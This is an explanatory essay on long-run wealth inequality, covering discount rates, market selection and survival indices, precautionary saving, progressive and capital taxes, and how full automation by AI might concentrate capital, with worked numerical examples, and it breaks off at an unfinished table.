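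Inequality would stay at that level if everyone saved the same fraction, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no shocks to their wealth. But some people will probably go on saving more than others. The rich save more today, and Trammell and Patel's argument does not depend on why. Big savers' wealth would keep growing faster than other people's, because their saving would no longer raise wages and lower returns.

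Large investors may also earn more on their capital. They can buy into private firms before the public can, and these firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000. If AI systems replace human entrepreneurs, fewer people will build fortunes from nothing. Trammell and Patel think better investment services for small savers could narrow the gap in returns but are unlikely to close it.

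Finally, the fortunes must last. In the past, wars destroyed many of them and heirs squandered others. A more stable world, longer lives and trusts that stop heirs from spending could prevent these losses. The argument also assumes that governments do not redistribute much through taxes or spending rules.

Under these conditions, Trammell and Patel conclude, the world will belong to those who

- start out richest,
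- are most patient, or at least save as if they were,
- invest in the way that is best for long-run growth, which they identify with something close to the Kelly rule, and
- are most willing and able to commit themselves to this behaviour.

When Trammell and Patel published the essay on 29 December 2025, Patel summed up by saying that the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would likely control all the galaxies.

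Patience may be less important than other items on this list. With logarithmic utility, a fortune grows at its return minus the owner's discount rate, ρ, so raising the return by one point has the same effect as lowering ρ by one point. The advantage from patience is limited, because at equal returns the fortune of someone who spends 3 per cent of their wealth each year grows only 3 points a year more slowly than that of an owner who spends nothing. Differences in returns have no such limit, and could easily exceed 3 points if the average return were 20 per cent or more. A head start also lasts a long time. At equal returns, an owner whose discount rate is one point lower would need about 690 years to catch up with a fortune a thousand times larger.

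In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that extreme inequality follows from the stated premises but thought several unstated ones were more doubtful. Humans would have to remain the main owners of capital even though AI systems could invest better than they do, and everyone would have to respect property rights indefinitely, even over whole galaxies.

### Would labour's share fall to zero?

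Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions the first step of the argument. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but sees only two ways for that share to approach 100 per cent. Either machines could be perfect substitutes for people in every task, making labour worthless, or capital could be a gross substitute for labour and grow without limit. The second route requires the gross return to stay above depreciation plus savers' impatience however much capital accumulates. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

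Albrecht is right that endless growth requires more than capital and labour being gross substitutes. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them rose from 1 to 2 in the economy with discount rates of 3 and 5 per cent, but output and incomes were the same at first. The gross return on capital would start at 8 per cent and fall towards 2.4 per cent as capital accumulated, which is less than the depreciation rate of 5 per cent. For growth to be endless, machines would also have to become more than three times as productive.

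He also argues that rapid progress hinders accumulation by making equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers require a net return of 3 per cent, the gross return must stay above 33 per cent. In the example, machines would then have to become nearly 14 times as productive. An economy that could double in a year would probably meet this condition at first, though perhaps not once land or energy became scarce.

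Trammell and Patel clarified in notes added on 8 and 9 January 2026 that by full automation they mean that every good, or a close substitute for it, could be made without labour, and that capital would be abundant. People might still work, and their wages might be very high. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* shows that this is possible with an example in which capital and labour are gross but not perfect substitutes and capital alone can keep output growing. As capital accumulates, wages rise while labour's share of income becomes small.

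Trammell and Patel also expect natural resources to eventually become scarce and take a large share of income. This would end the constant return but not necessarily help workers. If land were scarce and labour were not, landowners would receive the income, and patient people could buy the land.

The most patient household would end up owning all the capital even if labour's share never reached zero. If accumulation stopped with that share at 20 or 30 per cent, Becker's result would apply again. Labour's share determines how much everyone else has to live on, so Albrecht's criticism implies a less extreme outcome for those without capital but does not change who owns it.

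Another objection is that capital could become so plentiful that it earns nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) reports a version by the economist Garett Jones, offered as a thought experiment. If capital and labour are complements, a vast amount of capital drives capital's share of income to zero. If they are perfect substitutes, capital becomes as abundant and free as air. But in the second case, savers would stop adding capital once its return fell to the lowest discount rate, and nobody would keep replacing machines that earned nothing.

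Labour might also keep its value because people want some things, such as live music, from other people. Trammell examined this possibility in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, March 2026). Suppose that machine-made goods can raise well-being by at most 10 units and human performances by at most 1. As machine-made goods multiply, doubling them again eventually adds less to well-being than one more concert. Spending then shifts to performances, and labour's share of income approaches 100 per cent, although people could live well without any human work.

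Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because inventors keep finding new uses for capital. Americans drink far more soft drinks than they did a century ago, but original Coca-Cola's share of sales has fallen from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent, because other companies introduced new drinks. He also cites a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods at any given time. Yet labour's share fell as the country became richer, because technology made capital more useful. Time is also limited, so an evening at a human concert would mean giving up something that machines might do better.

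In a 2026 discussion with the economist Alex Imas, Trammell warned against predicting future demand from what billionaires buy now. He argued that we could learn little about how an American on $40,000 spends money today from how a person with forty times the average income spent it in medieval England.

Selection could itself reduce the demand for human work. Trammell expects wealth to pass increasingly to people who compete over how much they own, and so spend their money on more capital. He also mentions philanthropists who want to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. If they value each extra mind as much as the last, their σ is close to zero, and they would save almost everything as long as the return exceeded their ρ. Such owners might spend little on human work, such as live concerts, however rich they became. But if they start with a small share of wealth, they could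 take centuries to dominate total spending, and until then other people's tastes would determine the demand for labour.

### Saving to control AI labour

The prospect of automation could change how much people save before any automation happens. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human workers at an unknown date. From then on, the wages that went to workers go to whoever controls the AI workers, and wealthier households control more of them. A household's share depends on its capital relative to the average, raised to a power λ. A household with 10 per cent more capital gets 10 per cent more AI labour if λ is 1, and about 46 per cent more if λ is 4.

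Capital thus offers a second reward on top of its return, and the balance between this year and next becomes

u′(c₀) = β E[(1 + r) u′(c₁)] + p (λ/k) Σ βⁱ wᵢ u′(cᵢ).

Here E is the average over whether AI arrives next year, p is the probability that it does, k is the household's capital, and wᵢ and cᵢ are the wage and the household's consumption i years later. The last term is the value of the extra AI wages that one more unit of capital would secure.

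Maresca used logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.99, and assumed that productivity growth would jump from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year. He took arrival dates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and from the forecasting site Metaculus:

| Arrival dates from | λ | One-year interest rate | Thirty-year interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% |
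| Metaculus | 0 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Households at first save about 80 per cent of output when λ is 1, whereas when λ is 0 they initially consume more than the economy produces because they expect to be richer later. Interest rates are high because only capital counts towards the allocation, so anyone who lends money instead of buying capital wants compensation. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each household saves to get ahead of the others, but none gets ahead because all save equally.

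All the households in the model share the same ρ, so it does not show who would end up with the most capital if they differed. The second reward is a stream of future income, so a patient household would value it more. But it would also give impatient households a reason to keep capital that they would otherwise sell. Small differences in wealth could matter a great deal when AI arrives. If two owners start with equal wealth, have logarithmic utility and live only on capital, a one-point gap in their discount rates makes the more patient owner's fortune 22 per cent larger after twenty years. The larger fortune would bring 22 per cent more AI labour than the smaller one if λ is 1, and more than twice as much if λ is 4.

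The race also depends on the assumption that the total amount of AI labour is fixed. Maresca mentions that households could instead be allowed to invest in more AI workers, but leaves this for later research. A household that started with few AI workers could then save and buy more, as in the AK economy, so it would have less reason to sacrifice consumption beforehand.

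## Patience against accurate beliefs and attitudes to risk

Ruth and Tom both knew exactly what their savings would earn. When returns are uncertain, a patient person can save a great deal and still lose it by investing on false beliefs, while a less patient person with better forecasts gains it. Who ends up rich depends on how large the forecasting errors are and which risks people can trade. In a growing economy, it also depends on the curvature of each person's utility function, which is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they consume more.

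### The market selection hypothesis

According to the market selection hypothesis, markets move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces the idea to a debate about firms. Critics had objected that managers lack the information needed to maximise profits. Chicago economists, most famously Milton Friedman in 1953, replied that firms which happened to act like profit maximisers would grow and the others would shrink. In the 1960s Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama made a similar argument about financial markets. Cootner expected better forecasters to accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight in prices.

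This plausible argument went without a proof for decades. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved a version for traders who share a discount factor. If some of them have correct beliefs, everyone else's share of consumption eventually vanishes. In 2006 Blume and Easley extended the result to all economies that meet two conditions. Total consumption must stay between a fixed floor and ceiling, and markets must be complete, meaning people can buy a claim on consumption in any possible future, such as one that pays only if the next three harvests fail. In such an economy, whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

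### Deriving the survival index

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) combine patience and accuracy in a single number, the survival index, which they derive by comparing two traders' marginal utilities.

Consider a trader i who chooses how much to consume at date t after a particular history h, for example heads, heads, tails. The trader gives this history a probability of qᵢ(h). On the best plan,

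βᵢᵗ qᵢ(h) uᵢ′(cᵢ) = λᵢ π(h),

where π(h) is today's price of a unit of consumption delivered after that history and λᵢ is the value to the trader of an extra unit of initial wealth. Both traders face the same prices, so the prices cancel when we divide trader A's condition by trader B's:

u_A′(c_A)/u_B′(c_B) = (λ_A/λ_B) × (β_B/β_A)ᵗ × q_B(h)/q_A(h).

Suppose that each period's outcome is an independent draw and that outcome s has a true probability of pₛ. In the long run it then occurs in a fraction pₛ of all periods. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the ratio of marginal utilities grows at an average rate of

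(ln β_B − I_B) − (ln β_A − I_A), where Iᵢ = Σ pₛ ln(pₛ/qᵢₛ).

The quantity I is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and rises as the trader gives lower probabilities to the things that actually happen. The survival index is therefore

**ln β − I.**

If B has the higher index, the ratio of A's marginal utility to B's grows without limit. B cannot consume more than the economy produces, so B's marginal utility cannot fall to zero. A's marginal utility must therefore rise to infinity, which happens only if A's consumption falls toward zero. The curvature of the agents' utility functions affects how quickly it falls, but only the index determines whose consumption falls.

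### Betting on a coin

Suppose that total consumption is constant and a fair coin, tossed once a year, decides whose fields produce the harvest. Trader A knows that the coin is fair and has a β of 0.95. Trader B is more patient, with a β of 0.98, but thinks that heads is more likely than tails. B's fate depends on the size of this error:

| Trader | β | Believed chance of heads | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
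| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| B, slightly wrong | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.041 |
| B, more wrong | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.020 | 0.047 | −0.067 |

B takes over the economy despite being wrong if its belief is 0.60, but vanishes if its belief is 0.65. The dividing line is about 0.623.

Suppose utility is logarithmic. When B puts the probability of heads at 0.60, a year with a head multiplies B's consumption relative to A's by 1.24, because B has bought more claims on heads, and a year with a tail multiplies it by 0.83. A head and a tail together raise the ratio by about 2 per cent. When B puts the probability at 0.65, the factors are 1.34 and 0.72, and a head and a tail together lower the ratio by about 3 per cent.

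Luck can hide this trend for a long time. If the two start with equal consumption and B's belief is 0.60, B has a 31 per cent chance of being behind after a century and still a 5 per cent chance after a thousand years. At the dividing line there is no trend, and each trader keeps moving between owning almost everything and owning almost nothing.

Once B owns nearly everything, prices reflect B's slightly wrong beliefs. A claim that pays on heads costs 60 per cent as much as one that pays either way, although it is worth only half as much. A sees that claims on tails are underpriced and makes money from them, but spends too much of the gains to catch up.

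B would do better by learning from the tosses. A trader who starts with an open mind about the coin and updates by Bayes' rule gets ever closer to the truth, so the loss from error per toss falls towards zero. Blume and Easley found that learners still fall further behind for every quantity they have to estimate. With logarithmic utility, one extra unknown makes a trader's consumption fall relative to a rival's roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so a tenfold loss takes a hundredfold increase in time. A gap in discount factors compounds every year and eventually outweighs this loss, so false beliefs can make the more patient trader lose in the long run only if that trader never corrects them.

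Some economists have argued that traders with false beliefs could survive as a group even if each of them is likely to fail. If there were a thousand copies of the B whose beliefs are more wrong, each misjudging a different coin, the group's total consumption could grow relative to A's for centuries. The average of 1.34 and 0.72 is 1.03, and a few lucky members would more than make up for the losses of the rest. In 1991 Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann used this kind of reasoning to argue that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley object that it works only with an infinite number of traders. In any finite group, even the luckiest member's share eventually goes to zero, and so does the group's.

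The Kelly rule is to invest so as to maximise the expected growth rate of wealth. In the coin economy, that means putting half of one's savings on heads and half on tails, as A does. The rule covers how to invest savings but not how much to save. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that someone who follows it and also saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else will eventually own everything. A follows the rule but saves too little, and so loses to B, whose beliefs are slightly wrong.

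### Growing economies

Blume and Easley's proof relies on a ceiling on consumption. If the economy grows forever, the winner's consumption can rise without limit and their marginal utility can fall to zero. How fast it falls depends on σ, the curvature of utility, so σ matters here as it did for owners of capital in a fully automated economy.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, worked out a survival index for this case. In Yan's model, total consumption grows at an uncertain rate, markets are complete, and investors may hold mistaken beliefs about average growth. Only the investor with the lowest index survives. In the notation used here, with g for the long-run growth rate of consumption, v for its yearly volatility and e for the investor's error about average growth, the index is

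**ρ + σg + ½(e/v)².**

When there is no risk, the sum of the first two terms decides the winner. The last term comes from comparing marginal utilities, as in the coin economy. It is the relative entropy of a year's growth and measures how much the investor underestimates the likelihood of what actually happens. Without growth, the formula is the coin economy's index with the sign reversed, since −ln β is about ρ.

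Without risk and at 2 per cent growth, Anna's sum was 5 per cent and Ben's was 6, so Anna won. Now suppose that volatility is 3 per cent and Anna misjudges average growth by half a percentage point. The error adds 1.4 points to her index, so Ben wins. The effect is the same whether she is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

If everyone has the same ρ and σ, the most accurate investor wins even in an economy that grows without limit. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that the hypothesis holds if either total consumption or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that the result does not extend much further. Relative risk aversion is another name for curvature in these models, so a constant σ meets the condition.

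Yan's calibrations suggest that selection among investors with the same preferences is "excessively slow". A formula in Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, gives a sense of the speed. The mistaken investor's consumption typically shrinks relative to an accurate investor's at a rate of (e/v)²/(2σ) per year. With a volatility of 3 per cent and a σ of 2, an investor who starts with half of all consumption falls to a tenth after roughly these times:

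| Error about average growth | Equivalent rise in ρ | Years to fall from half to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 points | 0.35 points | 1,270 |
| 0.5 points | 1.4 points | 320 |
| 1 point | 5.6 points | 80 |

If volatility were 10 per cent, an investor with an error of half a percentage point would need about 3,500 years. Selection is slow because investors lose bets only as fast as events prove them wrong. At a volatility of 3 per cent, a statistician would need about 144 years of data to be reasonably sure that an estimate of average growth was off by half a percentage point.

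Yan also found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with large and lasting errors dominate the market. Patience can therefore make up for inaccurate beliefs, but so can a low σ. At 2 per cent growth, lowering σ from 2 to 1.5 helps an investor as much as lowering ρ by one percentage point.

The errors in these examples are constant. Majumdar let an investor's error change over time and found that the consumption share of an investor who is too optimistic in one decade and too pessimistic in the next still shrinks toward zero, because the squares of the errors add up. An investor whose errors shrink fast enough for the sum of their squares to stay finite keeps a share of consumption permanently.

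Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that survival and price impact are separate, so a trader whose share of consumption is vanishing can still influence prices. For instance, a pessimist may have bought most of the claims that pay out in a severe depression. These claims rarely pay anything, but they are worth so much when they do that the pessimist's demand for them can still affect prices today.

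Investors' desire to keep up with the general standard of living can also change the ranking. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2011) includes this desire in its model. The σ in the index then becomes σ + (1 − σ)b, where b is the strength of the desire. If b is above 1, a higher σ lowers the index in a growing economy, so the investor with the highest σ wins.

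Muraviev also let investors misjudge how much a public signal reveals about growth. An investor who ignores a useful signal can outlast one who trusts it too much. In one example, the true correlation between the signal and changes in growth is 0.5, and an investor who dismisses the signal as noise outlasts anyone who puts the correlation above 0.89.

### When people cannot bet on everything

All these results assume complete markets, in which anyone who disagrees with a forecast can bet against it. Real markets offer no way to bet on many events, so accurate traders may be unable to profit from other people's mistakes about them.

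Blume and Easley illustrate this with a market that has only one asset, which doubles a saver's money every period. One trader knows this, while another believes it triples the money. They are equally patient, with a σ of ½ and a β of about 0.35 per period, and both live on their savings. At this σ, a higher expected return makes people save more, so the accurate trader saves 25 per cent of wealth each period and the optimist 37.5 per cent. Both earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth rises by half relative to the accurate trader's each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader owns only 2.5 per cent of their combined wealth after nine periods.

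The optimist saves like a more patient person and so ends up owning most of the capital. If the market also offered an asset that paid only when the optimist was right, the accurate trader could profit by selling it to the optimist. In Blume and Easley's theory, the optimist's share of wealth would then shrink toward zero.

The outcome also depends on σ. When σ is above 1, people who expect a high return save less, since they can reach the same future consumption with smaller savings. A pessimist would then save more than the accurate trader and end up with most of the capital. When σ is exactly 1, expected returns do not affect saving, and neither trader would grow richer relative to the other.

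When markets are incomplete, even a patient trader with correct beliefs can be driven out. Blume and Easley report an example of this by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, in which people can hold only money and one risky asset. Constructed examples like this one show that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs.

### Separating risk from time

In the models so far, σ measures both how much people dislike changes in consumption from year to year and how much they dislike risk. These attitudes need not go together, since someone may be happy to consume little now and much later but refuse a gamble. Economists often use Epstein–Zin preferences to separate them. From here on, σ measures only the dislike of changes over time, and γ measures the dislike of risk.

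*Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) uses these preferences to split survival into two parts, how much people save and how they invest. When σ equals γ, the effects of false beliefs on the two parts offset each other, so which of two traders with the same σ wins depends only on patience and accuracy. When σ and γ differ, the effects no longer cancel, and a trader with false beliefs can win against an equally patient trader with accurate ones.

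Suppose that total consumption rises by 10 per cent in a good year and falls by 5 per cent in a bad one, and that the two are equally likely. Carla knows the odds, while David thinks that good years have a 60 per cent chance. Both have the same discount factor, a σ of 1 and a γ of 5, so they save the same fraction of their wealth. To make wealth grow as fast as possible, they should put half of their savings into claims on good years. Because they dislike risk, both put in less. Dindo's formulas give these shares:

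| Who owns nearly everything | Carla's savings in claims on good years | David's savings in claims on good years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carla | 36% | 38% |
| David | 43% | 45% |

David's optimism partly offsets his caution, so he is always closer to one half than Carla is. His wealth grows faster than hers in either case, and he eventually owns nearly everything. If he believed that good years had an 80 per cent chance, he would overshoot once he was rich, and both would survive.

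Carla could make up for her caution with patience. She would need a discount rate about 1.1 percentage points below David's to drive him out. If the gap were between 0.45 and 1.1 points, both would permanently keep a share of consumption.

David wins only if his risk aversion is higher than his σ. As Majumdar notes, Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that an investor with less accurate forecasts can dominate under this condition, even when everyone has the same preferences. Dindo also found cases in which the winner depends on luck. If γ is below 1 and one trader is wrongly pessimistic, each trader can have the advantage once rich, so whoever gets far enough ahead early may stay there.

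## Forces that leave capital with less patient owners

In Becker's steady state, only households whose discount rate ρ equals the return r own capital. Less patient people can keep some capital if their discount rates adjust to the return, if taxes give them a different return, or if they have another reason to save. They can also own capital for a time if patient owners die before buying all of it.

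### Discount rates that change with wealth

In 1968 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa let ρ depend on how much a person currently consumes. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, reviews the models that followed, including one by Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey from 1984. In a steady state each household i must satisfy

ρᵢ(cᵢ) = r,

and households with different tastes can all do so by consuming different amounts.

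Suppose the economy where output per head is k^0.3 has two households, which discount the future at 3.5 and 4.5 per cent a year when each consumes 1.4 a year. Each household's discount rate rises by half a percentage point for every extra 0.1 it consumes. The return on capital then settles at about 4 per cent. The more patient household consumes 1.50 and owns 72 per cent of the capital, while the other consumes 1.30 and owns the other 28 per cent.

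This division lasts only because the households become less patient as they get richer. If the second household receives a small windfall, it consumes more, which raises its ρ above the return, so it spends the windfall. If it suffers a loss, its ρ falls and it saves until it has recovered. If ρ instead fell as consumption rose, a windfall would make the household more patient, so it would save more and grow richer, while a loss would start a decline.

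Many economists find it odd to assume that the rich are less patient. Hayashi, like Fisher, considers the opposite more natural empirically. Andolfatto and Redekop (*Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, 1998) see no tendency for people to accumulate less as they grow wealthier. They add that in Lucas and Stokey's model, people with identical preferences would all end up with the same wealth. Hayashi also objects to the timing in Uzawa's approach, where a sudden change in spending alters a person's patience immediately and only while the change lasts. In 1993 Shouyong Shi and Larry Epstein made impatience, ρ, depend on the level of consumption a person is used to, which changes slowly, but their model still needs people used to high consumption to be less patient.

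If wealth makes people more patient, selection becomes stronger. Strulik's *Patience and prosperity* (2012) uses this assumption to explain why saving and growth rose together in Europe from the High Middle Ages onwards. Within a society, the same feedback widens differences in patience and wealth between families. In Hayashi's model, families build up patience through costly investment, such as education, and lose it if they neglect it. A family's patience and wealth can stay constant where its ρ equals r, but almost any departure from that point grows. Families that start with enough patience and wealth build up more of both, while the others stop investing in patience and eventually lose their capital. Initial wealth therefore helps determine who becomes patient. Hayashi shows that this division between families persists when capital has diminishing returns, provided they diminish slowly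 enough.

### Death and heirs

Each of Becker's households is a family line whose ρ never changes. Suppose instead that Ruth dies in year 40 and leaves her £641,000 to a son as impatient as Tom. He would spend about £81,000 in the first year, and the money would last about 71 years. An impatient family can therefore own a large fortune for generations.

Andolfatto and Redekop build an economy on this idea. Each year a fraction d of people die, and each heir receives the whole fortune but draws a new discount factor at random. People care only about their own lifetimes, so the chance of death makes them less willing to save. With constant wages and returns, a person accumulates capital only if

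β ≥ 1/[(1 + r)(1 − d)].

At a return of 4 per cent and a death rate of 2 per cent, this requires a ρ of at most 1.9 per cent, and Ruth's is slightly too high. Among people who live long enough, the patient retire on investment income and the impatient end up with only a wage. The heirs of patient people are on average less patient than they were, so capital keeps returning to people who spend it. For given wages and returns, the distribution of wealth settles into a single stable shape in which several types own capital.

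Differences in patience still produce some enormous fortunes. Stachurski and Toda (2019), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, study an economy of lenders and borrowers who may die at any time and whose wealth does not pass to heirs. While patient people live, their wealth grows each year by a factor of

G = [β(1 + r)]^(1/σ).

Only a fraction (1 − d)ⁿ of them survive for n years, by which time their wealth has multiplied by Gⁿ. The number of fortunes above a given size x is therefore proportional to x^(−α), where

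α = −σ ln(1 − d)/ln[β(1 + r)].

Economists call this a Pareto tail, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. With a death rate of 2 per cent, a σ of 1 and a return one point above the patient type's ρ, α is about 2, so a fortune twice as large is a quarter as common. If the gap is 1.35 points, α is about 1.5, and a fortune twice as large is a little over a third as common. The type with the lowest α dominates the very top, but it need not be the most patient type, because a lower σ or a longer life also fattens the tail.

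Stachurski and Toda prove that a Pareto tail appears in this economy if and only if discount factors differ. When everyone has the same β, the return settles at a level where nobody's wealth grows, however long they live. Death prevents patient people as a group from taking over the capital stock, but the few who live longest become far richer than the rest.

### Newcomers without capital

Population growth also keeps the most patient households from owning everything. In the model by Bouché and Pakhnin, new people arrive with no capital, existing households don't provide for them, and everyone lives forever. The patient newcomers need a return above ρ₁, the lowest discount rate, to accumulate capital. Older patient households keep getting richer at that return, but the arrivals keep average wealth constant.

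Whether anyone else owns capital depends on how far the return stays above ρ₁. Suppose for a moment that only the most patient type saves, and call the resulting return r*. Other types will hold capital if

ρ₂ < r*,

where ρ₂ is the second-lowest discount rate. If ρ₂ is higher, the less patient newcomers consume their wages and never start to save.

The return r* cannot exceed ρ₁ + σn, where n is the rate of population growth, because the patient households' wealth would otherwise grow faster than the population. With a ρ₁ of 3 per cent and logarithmic utility, the economy with output of k^0.3 gives these values:

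| Population growth | Share of newcomers who are patient | r* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 4.3% |

A household that discounts at 5 per cent owns nothing in any of these cases, while one that discounts at 3.2 per cent owns capital in all of them. Population growth therefore leaves capital only with households that are nearly as patient as the most patient ones. Public debt and a tax on wages can allow less patient households to own capital too, because they leave less private saving to finance capital, which raises the return. A subsidy to capital raises the return to savers directly.

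### Uncertain wages

When wages are uncertain, precautionary saving leaves some capital with households whose ρ is above r. Suppose that a household's wage falls by half in one randomly chosen year out of twenty, that its σ is 2 and that capital earns 3 per cent. In a bad year without savings, an extra pound is worth four times as much to it as in a normal year. Averaged over both kinds of year, an extra pound next year is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 times as much as a pound in a normal year now. A household without savings therefore puts something aside in a normal year if

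(1 + r) × 1.15 > 1 + ρ,

which holds for any ρ below about 18 per cent.

Since everyone now wants a reserve, the most patient households would accumulate without limit if the return were as high as their discount rate, ρ₁, so the return must settle below everyone's discount rate. Ignoring wages, a very large fortune then shrinks by about (ρ − r)/σ a year, where ρ is the owner's discount rate and r is the return. If r is 2.9 per cent and σ is 2, the fortune shrinks by 0.05 per cent a year when ρ is 3 per cent and by about 1 per cent when ρ is 5 per cent. Patient people therefore hold much larger reserves, though everyone holds some at times.

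Uncertain wages do not explain the largest fortunes. Stachurski and Toda prove that when people live forever, have constant discount factors and can invest only in safe assets, wealth cannot have a fatter tail than income, even if some people are more patient than others. This is because savings from good years eventually disappear. Actual wealth has a fatter tail than income, so explaining it requires something else, such as death, risky investments or discount factors that change over a person's life.

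Uncertainty can also change the effect of Uzawa's assumption that people become less patient as they consume more. Hashimzade, Kirsanov and Kirsanova (2023) found that in an economy with uncertain incomes and a borrowing limit, this assumption can make wealth considerably more unequal than a constant ρ does, though one would expect it to make wealth more equal.

### Progressive taxes

All households in Becker's economy earn the same return. With a progressive income tax they still do before tax, but richer people keep less of each extra pound. If m is the tax rate on a household's last pound of income, the steady state requires

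(1 − m) r = ρ.

Sarte (1997), in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium*, showed that people with different discount rates can all keep an income from capital when taxes are progressive.

Suppose that the two households discount at 3 and 5 per cent, and that the government takes nothing from incomes up to 1.2 a year and half of everything above that. The patient household saves until it is in the upper bracket, where it keeps half of the return. It is content when that half equals 3 per cent, so the return before tax must be 6 per cent. The impatient household keeps the full 6 per cent while its income is below 1.2. That is more than its ρ, so it saves. Above 1.2 it would keep only 3 per cent, so it stops there. If the government returns the revenue in equal untaxed payments, the outcome is:

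| | No tax | Progressive tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return before tax | 3% | 6% |
| Capital per head | 6.61 | 4.19 |
| Wage | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Impatient household's share of capital | 0% | 25% |
| Patient household's consumption | 1.63 | 1.39 |
| Impatient household's consumption | 1.23 | 1.26 |

The tax greatly reduces the capital stock, and the impatient household consumes only slightly more than before, even though it owns a quarter of the capital and receives half of the tax revenue.

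Whether the impatient household owns anything depends on the details of the tax. If the upper rate were below 40 per cent, the return before tax would settle below 5 per cent and the household would not save. It would also not save if the tax-free band were smaller than the wage, because it would then pay the upper rate on any income from savings. A flat tax would not lead the household to save either, because it lowers everyone's return equally.

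Sarte found that income inequality can rise as taxes become more progressive. In *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model*, Sorger (2002) found that a progressive income tax allows infinitely many steady states in which all households own capital, so patience and the tax schedule alone may not determine how much each household owns.

Progressive taxes also leave capital with less patient people in a growing economy. In *The Dynamics of Growth and Income Inequality under Progressive Taxation*, people with different discount rates keep stable shares of wealth. If everyone has the same σ, this requires after-tax returns to differ by as much as discount rates do. The higher the pre-tax return, the smaller the difference in tax rates needed. A two-point gap in discount rates requires tax rates that differ by 10 points at a return of 20 per cent, and by 33 points at a return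 of 6 per cent.

### Capital taxes and spending rules after full automation

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all work, a steeply progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to limit inequality. They reject a flat tax on consumption with the revenue shared equally because, although it does not discourage saving, ownership still eventually becomes completely concentrated. To prevent this, the present value of a person's future taxes must be a larger fraction of a large fortune than of a small one.

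They especially favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. People tend to care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own future consumption, and roughly half of what they leave is money they did not live to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on living owners would. A tax on land would not be enough, because natural resources currently earn only about 5 per cent of income.

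Investors can avoid a tax on capital by moving their capital abroad, and high returns make this easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax, and then invests all new money in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade if the return is 5 per cent, and within a year if it is 100 per cent. They conclude that the tax needs international agreement, which may become harder to reach because a tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

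Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. With logarithmic utility and no wages, owners spend a fraction equal to their discount rate, ρ. A minimum of 3 per cent would make owners who discount at 1 and 2 per cent spend the same fraction, so neither would gain on the other. Someone who discounts at 5 per cent would still fall behind both by two percentage points a year. Trammell and Patel therefore mention that a maximum spending rate might also be necessary, to stop people from using up the assets they and their heirs depend on.

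American foundations already have to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel think this rule will be close to meaningless when returns are many times higher, and a foundation that earned 20 per cent could still grow by 15 per cent a year. But a private owner who earned the same return and spent only 1 per cent would see their wealth grow by 19 per cent, so a rule that applied only to foundations would shift the share of wealth towards patient individuals.

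Limits on inequality could also favour a trait other than patience. Trammell and Patel expect that if governments permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, the families with the most children would eventually dominate.

### Owners who affect the return

Becker assumed that even a sole owner of capital takes the return as given. Sorger dropped this assumption, and Pichler and Sorger (2006), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model*, call it inconsistent with the theorem's conclusion.

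Consider a household with capital k that knows how the total capital stock K affects both the return and its own wage. It stops saving when

r + k r′(K) + w′(K) = ρ.

An extra machine earns r and lowers the return on everything else the household owns, which is the second term, but it also raises the household's wage, which is the third. A large owner loses more from the lower return than it gains from the higher wage, so it stops early. The opposite is true of a small owner, who may save even when r is below its ρ. With output per head of k^0.3 and equal numbers of families that discount at 3 and 5 per cent, this rule gives:

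| Families of each type | Return | Share of each patient family | Share of each impatient family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
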